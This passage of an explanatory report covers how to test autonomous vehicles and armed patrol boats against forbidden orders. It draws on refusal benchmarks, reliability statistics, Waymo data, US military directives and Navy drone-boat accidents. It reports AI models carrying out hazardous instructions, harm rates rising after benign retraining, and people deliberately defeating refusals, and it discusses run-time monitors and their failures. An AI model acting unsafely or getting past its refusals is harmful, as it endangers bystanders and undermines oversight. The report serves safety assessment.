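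A low rate of harm can also hide incompetence. In Chang's test, Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in 3 per cent of hazardous runs, refused in 3 per cent and failed at the task in the other 94 per cent. When the researchers gave another model, π0.5, extra training on harmless tasks, its rate of harm rose from 19 to 35 per cent. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern, including on a physical robot arm. A vehicle that passes its refusal tests may therefore fail them after an update that only improves its driving.

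The figures for safe tasks overstate false refusals somewhat, because Alt counted every safe task left undone, even when the model had stopped to ask a question or a movement had failed. Under step-by-step control, 37 per cent of the unfinished tasks followed a failed movement. Even so, no model did well on both measures, as each either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the dangerous trials or left at least a fifth of the safe tasks undone.

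Older results support the same conclusion. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) found frequent violations across 1,350 hazardous tasks. *ARC* (2026) reports results from a Google DeepMind benchmark called ASIMOV, which is unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name. Every major model tested had a constraint violation rate of at least 30 per cent when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models, including GPT-5, are now well behind the best. However, people can also deliberately defeat a model's refusals, so these vehicles still need a run-time monitor.

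Most of this evidence comes from robot arms, and there is less on vehicles. You et al. included only six cases in which an instruction conflicts with safety. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) gives an example of a correct refusal, in which a simulated car is told to turn left at 8 m/s without stopping and goes straight on when the turn would cause a collision. The car loses points for leaving its route, so a benchmark with a single driving score would penalise it for refusing.

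Qu and colleagues gave their driving model a forecast of each possible action's outcome, and its collision rate in simulated merging fell from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent. They also instructed it never to choose an action forecast to be dangerous if a safe one was available. It followed that instruction in 98.7 per cent of decisions, but at two decisions a second, that still means a breach about every 40 seconds, which is far too often for a prohibition. Removing the dangerous options before the model chooses would prevent those breaches, although the car could still collide if the forecast is wrong.

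## Deciding what counts as a pass

Suppose the patrol boat receives 20 forbidden orders and refuses them all. A boat that carries out 5 per cent of forbidden orders would still refuse all 20 in 36 per cent of such tests. "No violations seen" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs and the violation rates they rule out.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance of a violation in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be at most 1 − C, where C is the required confidence. Solving for n gives:

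n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, this comes to 298.1, so the boat needs 299 clean runs. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of clean runs needed is approximately 3 divided by the rate.

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, "95 per cent confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the boat's failure rate is within the limit, which also depends on what people knew about the boat before the test.

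The limit may also be too loose. A boat that violates its constraint in 1 per cent of missions will do so in about 10 of every 1,000.

The test also sometimes rejects good boats. A boat with a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent limit, completes 299 runs without a violation only about 74 per cent of the time. If the tester allows one violation, the test needs 473 runs. The good boat then passes 92 per cent of the time, while a boat at 1 per cent still passes only 5 per cent.

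Testers must choose the test plan before the first run. If they extend a 299-run test to 473 runs whenever they see one violation, a boat that commits a violation in 1 per cent of runs passes nearly 8 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer can take the 299-run test up to five times and submit the best result, that boat passes 22 per cent of the time. The record should therefore include every attempt.

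### Two limits, one decision

The earlier criterion for rejecting orders allowed the boat to carry out at most 1 in 1,000 forbidden orders and to refuse at most 20 in 1,000 permitted ones. At 95 per cent confidence, a test could look like this:

| Error | Highest acceptable rate | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0.1% | 2,995 forbidden orders | None carried out |
| False refusal | 2% | 1,000 permitted orders | At most 12 refused |

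The second test allows 12 refusals instead of 20 so that a boat is unlikely to pass by luck. A boat with a true refusal rate of exactly 2 per cent refuses 20 orders on average, but it refuses 12 or fewer less than 5 per cent of the time.

The boat passes only if it meets both limits, so obeying more permitted orders can't make up for carrying out forbidden ones. A boat that exceeds either limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. But requiring both also gives a good boat two ways to fail. One that carries out 1 in 10,000 forbidden orders and refuses 1 per cent of permitted ones passes both tests only about 59 per cent of the time.

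These limits are the same for all violations, although straying 5 m into the zone is much less serious than ramming the protected ship. A buyer could instead accept a rate of 1 per cent for entries of up to 20 m, 0.1 per cent for deeper ones and 0.001 per cent for ramming. The boat would then need 299, 2,995 and about 300,000 clean runs. At one hour per run, the ramming test would take 34 years. False refusals also need a stricter limit for urgent tasks such as rescues.

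### Independence, conditions and updates

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester does 30 runs a day for ten days, and the boat's compass goes wrong on certain days. If all the runs on a given day pass or fail together, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. In a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, 299 repeats of one scene count as a single run.

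Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence between test runs by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous run failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when independence was in doubt, the confidence that a cautious assessor could justify first rose and then fell towards zero as failure-free results accumulated. A very long failure-free record can come from a long spell of easy conditions, even if the software is poor.

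The second assumption is that test conditions resemble those in service. If a tenth of patrols take place in high waves, and the boat breaks the limit only on 5 per cent of those, it breaks the limit on 0.5 per cent of all patrols but could still pass any number of test runs in calm water.

The third assumption, that the software stays the same, fails most often in practice. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so strictly, every update resets the count to zero. Engineers can keep some of the evidence by showing that the change can't affect certain behaviour, for example because it only altered the log format. Salako and Muhammad also point to methods that give partial credit for earlier operation when an assessor has good grounds to believe the new version is no worse. Those grounds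 have to be specific, because one of the robot models in the refusal tests caused more harm after extra training on harmless tasks, and its developers could easily have described that training as an improvement.

### Harms too rare to test

The classic statement of the limit is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research organisation RAND. It applies the zero-failure formula to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

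That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

Waymo has since driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, nearly the first distance of 275 million. But it drove them in service, while its software and territory were changing. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet now drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter. Even at that pace, a new software version would need well over a year to drive 275 million miles of its own, so the 2016 argument about proof before release still holds.

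### Using what is already known

Testers may need fewer runs if they count evidence from before the test, such as design reviews, simulations and experience with similar boats. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states a degree of belief about the violation rate and updates it with each result. The starting belief is hard to choose, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

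Conservative Bayesian inference limits the problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports and then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the evidence makes the assessor 90 per cent confident that the patrol boat's violation rate is at most 0.1 per cent, and the contract requires at most 1 per cent. The worst case consistent with this is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above 1 per cent. After n clean runs:

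confidence = 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence reaches 95 per cent after 83 runs, compared with 299 under the earlier formula. If the assessor starts at only 50 per cent, the boat needs 326 runs. The saving comes entirely from the evidence the assessor had before the runs, so a buyer should ask how the assessor arrived at 90 per cent.

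A single failure can reduce confidence in a system far more than its share of the record suggests. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records what kind of mistake it was, a cautious assessor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. If the log records only "failure", the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number, which is dangerously optimistic.

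With weaker starting evidence, no number of correct decisions is enough. The assessor may have reason to believe that a good monitor rarely errs, but be unable to rule out that a good monitor never makes this particular kind of mistake. Under the most sceptical reading, a single such mistake then proves that the monitor isn't good. These worst cases use invented numbers, but they are a strong reason to log violations and false refusals separately.

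### Counting near misses and minor crashes

Less serious events happen more often, so testers can measure their rate sooner. Suppose one near miss in 100 turns into a violation. To show that violations occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of the boat's runs, testers would only have to show that near misses occur in fewer than 10 per cent, which takes 29 runs without a near miss.

This assumes that the ratio is known and stays the same. Waymo's record gives a rough check. Its cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone. At the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes for human drivers, about ten of those would have been serious, but only about three were. Here the ratio overestimated the number of serious crashes, but with another vehicle it could underestimate it. Some violations also have no precursor. A boat may keep a perfect distance on every run until it mistakes the protected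 ship for a fishing boat and sails straight in.

Distance is the usual precursor measure at sea. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) builds on a method that measures the minimum passing distance in 22 standard encounters with a high risk of collision. Those encounters are good for comparing two versions of the software but, like any hand-picked set of scenes, they don't show how often a vessel would pass too close to another in service.

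### Comparing the vehicle with people

A buyer can also ask whether the vehicle does better than the people it replaces. Waymo's vehicles had three crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even the upper end of a 95 per cent interval around three is about nine, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

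An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gap for crashes overall. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Such comparisons assume that both sides drive on similar roads and count the same events. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the streets it uses, and raises those for injuries because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the result doesn't carry over to other roads. In a June update, Waymo (2026) wrote that its safety performance held up as it expanded to airports and gathered enough data in Atlanta. This is useful evidence about some changes in conditions, though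 it comes from the company itself.

An overall figure can also hide a weak spot. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception. Yet Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark, so a city's result can depend on which crashes are counted. Neither measure includes the taxi that passed a school bus in Austin, because it hit nobody. A crash comparison can't show whether a vehicle obeys a prohibition, and for the patrol boat there may be no human record to compare with.

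### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. It can reduce testing by splitting one claim into several. Suppose the patrol boat's main software heads into the zone in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, and its monitor fails to stop it in fewer than 1 per cent of those cases. If the two fail independently, the boat enters the zone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Showing each claim with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 clean runs, or 598 in total, whereas showing the 1 in 10,000 limit with the same confidence by testing the whole boat would take 29,956. Confidence in the combined result is lower, at about 90 per cent, because either claim could be wrong.

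Leahy and colleagues say this kind of division is normal for conventional systems but has to change for systems that reason about what they sense and plan. Independence is again the weak point. If the main software and the monitor share a radar, the 598 runs prove much less than they seem to.

Salako and Muhammad describe two guides to writing and judging such arguments. The standard UL 4600 gives a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind claims about autonomous products. Assurance 2.0, which is a method rather than a standard, requires writers to explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. The patrol boat's shared radar would be a defeater. Without a serious list of defeaters, a case can become a collection of favourable evidence.

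Waymo, for example, says it judges readiness by its safety case and uses its crash record as a check afterwards. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes scenario tests in which another road user creates a conflict and the car must take urgent evasive action. A stationary school bus creates no such conflict, so a safety case needs separate evidence that the car obeys school bus law.

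A safety case also goes out of date. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a vehicle should detect when new surroundings or its own learning have weakened the original verification, and alert its users. They cite "dynamic assurance cases", which track information that may change after deployment, as a step towards this. The software that detects such changes would also need to be verified.

### Graded scores

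The sample-size formulas count each run only as a pass or a failure and ignore how far within its limit the boat stayed. In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) proposed scoring encounters under the collision regulations at sea from 0 to 100 per cent, after finding that many researchers claimed "compliance" with those rules without defining it.

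Woerner and colleagues score safety separately from compliance with the rules. The safety score starts from the closest distance between two vessels and uses four thresholds, with linear interpolation between them in the simplest version. The values below are illustrative, because Woerner and colleagues let the evaluator choose them.

| Threshold | Closest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 400 m or more | 100% |
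| Minimum acceptable | 200 m | 60% |
| Near miss | 100 m | 20% |
| Assumed collision | 20 m or less | 0% |

A vessel that passes at 150 m scores 40 per cent. The angle matters too, since crossing just ahead of another vessel's bow is more dangerous than passing behind its stern at the same distance. The evaluator can combine the distance and angle scores in several ways. If a vessel scores 100 per cent for distance and 0 for angle, an equally weighted sum gives 50 per cent, but multiplying the scores gives 0. Multiplication is better when both scores have to be satisfactory.

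A vessel loses points from its compliance score for specific mistakes. For example, a vessel with right of way must normally keep its course and speed. By default, it loses no points for changing course by up to 2 degrees and 50 points for changing course by 30 degrees or more, so it loses 25 points for a turn of 16 degrees. It loses nothing if it had to turn to avoid a collision. Some mistakes are outright failures, such as turning to port when two vessels meet head-on. Woerner and colleagues leave the pass mark to the certifying agency, but require a satisfactory level in every category of rules.

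Graded scores make small tests more informative. Thirty clean runs rule out only violation rates above about 10 per cent. But if the closest distances in those runs average 620 m and most lie within 20 m of that, ordinary steering errors are very unlikely to take the boat inside 500 m. This inference covers only the kinds of error that occurred in the test, so it can't exclude a rare failure such as a misidentified ship.

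The scores also depend on the settings. Lowering the preferred distance from 400 to 200 m, for example, can raise an encounter's score from 60 to 100 per cent. The settings should therefore be fixed in the criteria before the test, like any other threshold.

### Whether an average may excuse a grave violation

If the patrol boat scores 100 per cent in 99 runs and rams the protected ship in the next, its average is 99 per cent. Some people would accept that average. They could argue that no vehicle is perfect and that what matters is the total harm compared with the alternative. A rule that rejected any fleet after one serious crash would have taken Waymo's taxis off the road after the first of their three serious crashes, even though human drivers would have had 58 by the company's figures. Strict rules also penalise thorough testing, since a boat that does 3,000 runs has more chances to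 fail than one that does 300.

The opposite argument is that ramming is not really prohibited if enough good runs can offset it. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, make a technical version of this point about planning software for ships. They argue that adding all objectives into one number obscures which matters most, and that changing a single weight can alter the vessel's behaviour. Their method instead ranks legal concerns, as a rulebook does. They tested it on seven encounters with up to four vessels. For every violation in the final plans, they could show that a rule of higher or unranked priority had forced it, or that no available manoeuvre would have avoided it.

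The average can also misstate the risk in service. If the boat rams a ship in one test run out of 100, the risk in each future run isn't necessarily 1 per cent. If a software defect caused the ramming, the boat may ram a ship every time the same conditions return, and those conditions may be much more common in service than in the test.

Averages suit minor errors and comparisons of large fleets, provided that the evaluator reports grave events separately, as Waymo does with serious injuries. A grave violation should stop an acceptance test until engineers find the cause. If the boat had no lawful alternative, the run need not count against it. If the engineers find and repair a defect, the software has changed, so the count of clean runs starts again from zero. If they can't find the cause, the boat should fail regardless of its average.

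## Military approval and the record of military tests

The patrol boat is unarmed in most of these examples, and the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover unarmed vehicles. If the Navy gave the boat a gun and let its software choose targets, three senior officials would have to approve it before full development and again before it entered service.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

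### What the weapon has to show

Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

This stop-or-ask rule is the part of the directive closest to a testable refusal. Suppose the watch officer authorises the armed boat to stop an attacking speedboat inside a 2 km square within the next ten minutes. If the speedboat leaves the square after six minutes, the boat must break off or ask. A tester can stage this and check the log. The tester should also jam the radio, because a boat that asks and gets no reply must not keep firing. The directive doesn't specify how long the boat may wait for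 an answer.

Test results are harder to interpret when the adversary adapts, because the formula for clean runs assumes that the chance of a violation stays the same from run to run. An opponent who discovers that a false position broadcast lures the boat into the zone will send one on every patrol, so a weakness that appears in one random test in 1,000 could appear every time in war. Testers therefore need a team that plays the enemy, sees the results of each run and can change its tactics before the next.

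The weapon must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and a weapon can't satisfy it by never engaging anything. The patrol boat involved the same trade-off between violations and false refusals, but here nobody has specified the acceptable rates.

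The directive has no numerical pass marks. The right-hand column below gives illustrative values of the kind a programme would have to supply for the armed boat.

| Demand in the directive | Who sets the threshold | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Works against adaptive adversaries | Programme | No attack on a civilian vessel in 299 runs against a team free to change tactics |
| Ends or refers an engagement outside its limits | Programme | Stops firing within 1 s of the target leaving the area, in every run |
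| Can be reprogrammed with "sufficient rapidity" | Programme | Corrected software on board and retested within 72 hours |
| Has controls that trained operators readily understand | Programme | At least 95 of 100 operators stop the gun within 3 s |
| Allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Programme and reviewers | Operators reject at least 99 of 100 unlawful targets planted among lawful ones |
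| Has senior approval | Directive | Three approvals before development and three before fielding |
| Has a completed legal review | Directive | Signed review before fielding |

Only the last two rows are complete as written, and they concern paperwork. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets no deadline.

It makes sense to leave out numerical error limits, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles and a boat that patrols among fishing vessels shouldn't have the same ones. But a programme might then choose its limits after seeing the results. The two reviews could prevent this. Before development, reviewers must verify that test plans exist, so they could also require each plan to include its pass marks. Before fielding, they could compare the results with those marks.

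### Testing after an update

After the initial operational tests, the services must test further changes to a system to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states" and test each one if the Pentagon's operational test office directs it.

The armed boat might have five states: patrol, approach, warn, engage and return. A table showing which state can follow which would have 20 entries for moves between different states. If an update lets the boat go straight from "patrol" to "engage", only one entry changes, but the boat can now fire without a warning. Under the directive, such a change may require another operational test of the whole system. Checking the table for changes is a sensible way to find dangerous updates, but it would miss an update that leaves the table unchanged and makes the boat worse at recognising fishing vessels.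 Testers would need to repeat the identification tests to find that problem.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon don't need the three officials' approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that engage objects to defend deployed remote-controlled or autonomous vehicles;
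- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

Systems exempt from the senior review still have to go through testing and legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even though the weapon may be capable of much more. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same article describes the Turkish Kargu-2, which reportedly attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data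 link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, but its maker disputes this.

Since a tester can't observe an intention, one test is to try to make a semi-autonomous weapon fire at something nobody selected. For the armed boat, this would include cutting the link just after the operator selects a target, then moving a different vessel into the target's place. If only a software setting stops the boat from choosing its own targets, the tester should also check who can change that setting.

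The phrase "specific target group" is another weak point. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but the directive explicitly excludes a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. A programme could settle this with numerical limits, such as cancelling the operator's selection once any target has moved 500 m from the group or ten minutes have passed.

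### How much human judgement

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has never required a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the surroundings.

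The directive sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. A Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe current practice, and Just Security knew of no report that the US had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

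### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on military and intelligence AI that calls for systems that respect the chain of command. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and told it to review the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and it is unclear whether it has issued one internally. The January 2023 version is therefore still the best public guide to what must be demonstrated about a weapon.

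NSPM-11 itself calls for "rigorous" testing, again without numbers, and defines four qualities that military AI should have:

- **Reliability:** performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones.
- **Steerability:** the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.
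- **Controllability:** the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

Most of this concerns obedience. A boat that carried out every order, lawful or not, could score well on steerability and controllability. The memorandum separately requires AI to operate within the law, but it doesn't define a quality for refusing forbidden actions, so a tester would have to add a measure of refusal.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects crews from a supplier switching off their equipment. It also means that a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous defect in the patrol boat shouldn't be able to stop the fleet on its own, so the contract needs a fast way to report the defect and a government official with the authority to act on it.

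The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favours models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. If suppliers' own prohibitions disappear, the military has to write the ones it needs into the vehicle's constraints and test them.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, questioned the speed of the rewrite. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to deaths of US and allied troops, and that enemies might provoke such accidents by manipulating weapons fielded in haste. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Soldiers have a strong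 interest in weapons that work, but that interest protects fishing crews less than it protects the soldiers.

### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Under the draft, autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control. They would also have to supply monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target choice.

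Those records would help testers most, because they could show whether the armed boat held fire after recognising a fishing crew or failed to see it. The other functions are easy to demonstrate once on a quiet range but much harder to guarantee. For example, manual control is useless when the enemy jams the radio. A related bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would have personnel "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons, which is impossible when a boat is out of contact. Lawmakers would have to require such boats to stay in contact or specify how long a gap is acceptable.

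The draft also creates a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To calculate how often these events occur, evaluators would need the services to report operating hours as well.

The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June. The annual defence bill was still before Congress in early December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding chip export controls to it. The committee's requirements are therefore not yet law, and the final bill could drop or change them.

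Lawmakers are also looking at software that doesn't fire weapons itself. A House version of the bill, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system.

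If the unarmed patrol boat wrongly reports a ferry as hostile and a missile battery on shore fires on the ferry, the boat may have caused the deaths even though the directive doesn't cover the boat. An error can also come from stored data. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. In such a case, a weapon that hits its assigned target would pass its own tests.

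### The test office and its guidance

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major weapons programmes and judges whether the results meet the standard. The Senate draft would give this office a central role in checking autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress decides the final amount.

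The armed services carry out most of the tests themselves, so a smaller office wouldn't necessarily mean fewer tests. But fewer independent people would be able to notice when a test plan includes only calm water and cooperative targets, so the service that wants a weapon would have more influence over whether it passes.

The office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024. NSPM-11 ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The methods are to be reviewed before any publication, and some may stay classified. LawAI notes that the 2026 defence act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. Such a framework would help assess a boat's image recognition but wouldn't cover the boat's brakes, radio or crew.

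In December 2025, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations after comparing Pentagon test policy with the practice of leading companies, which test in repeated short cycles. Short cycles suit software that changes often, but they leave less time to collect clean runs on any one version.

The new military command for drones adds urgency. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027 and that its mission includes building unmanned forces rapidly.

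### Legal reviews and the evidence they need

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

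Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test method. A lawyer can review a rifle largely from its design and ammunition, but to review a weapon that selects its own targets, the lawyer also needs to know which targets it will select.

Suppose the armed boat recognises 95 per cent of hostile vessels and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for hostile. In a busy strait with 990 civilian vessels and 10 hostile ones, it would label about 10 civilian vessels and 9 or 10 hostile ones as hostile, so roughly half of its targets would be civilian. In an area that civilian ships have left, the same software would make almost no such mistakes. The lawyer therefore needs the error rates, the test conditions and an estimate of traffic where the boat will operate.

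The review may then approve the boat only for certain places or weather. Engineers have to turn those limits into constraints, and testers have to check that the boat obeys them. A change in software or targets can undermine the review, so the directive requires lawyers to examine modifications too.

Britain has joined the protocol and carries out Article 36 reviews. Its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can consist of setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand, so an armed boat that attacks only within an area and time chosen by an officer might satisfy both this policy and the US one, although the British wording sounds stricter. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a set of rules for making AI dependable. As with "appropriate", somebody still has to translate "context-appropriate"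 into limits and error rates for a particular weapon before testers can apply it.

International rules are less developed. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and the UN wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous ones by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because states disagree about how to define these weapons. The group of government experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Even if a treaty banned some weapons outright, a country would still need tests to show that its own weapons fell outside the ban.

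### How closely programmes follow the rules

The Pentagon doesn't publish the results of its senior reviews. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons passed or failed, or what error rates officials accepted.

GAO's audit covered only ten of the 378 AI projects that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, surveying ten parts of the department about one project each. Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that three of these projects involved weapons for target recognition or seeing through camouflage. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four of the ten projects said that no requirements matched the department's principles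 for responsible AI. Respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output.

Ten selected projects don't establish a rate for all 378, and a project may have good safety requirements under another name. Still, a tester can't check a principle that never became a requirement. The office responsible for these principles was also understaffed, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

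### The drone boat trials

The most detailed public accounts of unmanned boats going wrong come from US Navy trials off California in 2025. These accounts rely partly on unnamed sources, so any judgement about the causes is tentative.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test the month before. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit the stalled boat from the side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. One of the boats came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies.

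The implementation failed, because one boat stopped unexpectedly and the other didn't avoid it. The criterion was hardly at fault, since "do not hit a stationary boat" is among the simplest prohibitions at sea. The test procedure seems to have been weak too. If range staff had stopped every boat as soon as one stalled, the second boat's error would probably have done no damage. A stalled boat in the path of a moving one is also easy to simulate before a live test.

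A few weeks before the collision, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical treatment.

This resembles a violation that nobody ordered. A useful criterion would be "no thrust while under tow, whatever command arrives", with a physical switch that disconnects the engine. Testers could check this by tying a boat to a dock, turning the switch off and sending full-throttle commands. It is unclear whether the trial had such a rule and the crew or the software broke it, or whether no one had written one.

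A person familiar with both accidents told Reuters that they resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Components that pass their own tests might still fail when connected, so the complete boat must be tested too. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

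The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that, in a trial that May, more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software stopped accepting commands and idled, which was their fail-safe. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and a risk to life.

If the boats idled as designed, the fail-safe worked but its criterion was poor, because idling boats drift and have to be towed back. The software also failed to carry out valid orders, which is an implementation fault. A dozen boats failed at the same time, which suggests a shared cause, so testers should count it as one failure. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that the reported problems did not reveal fundamental flaws in its technology.

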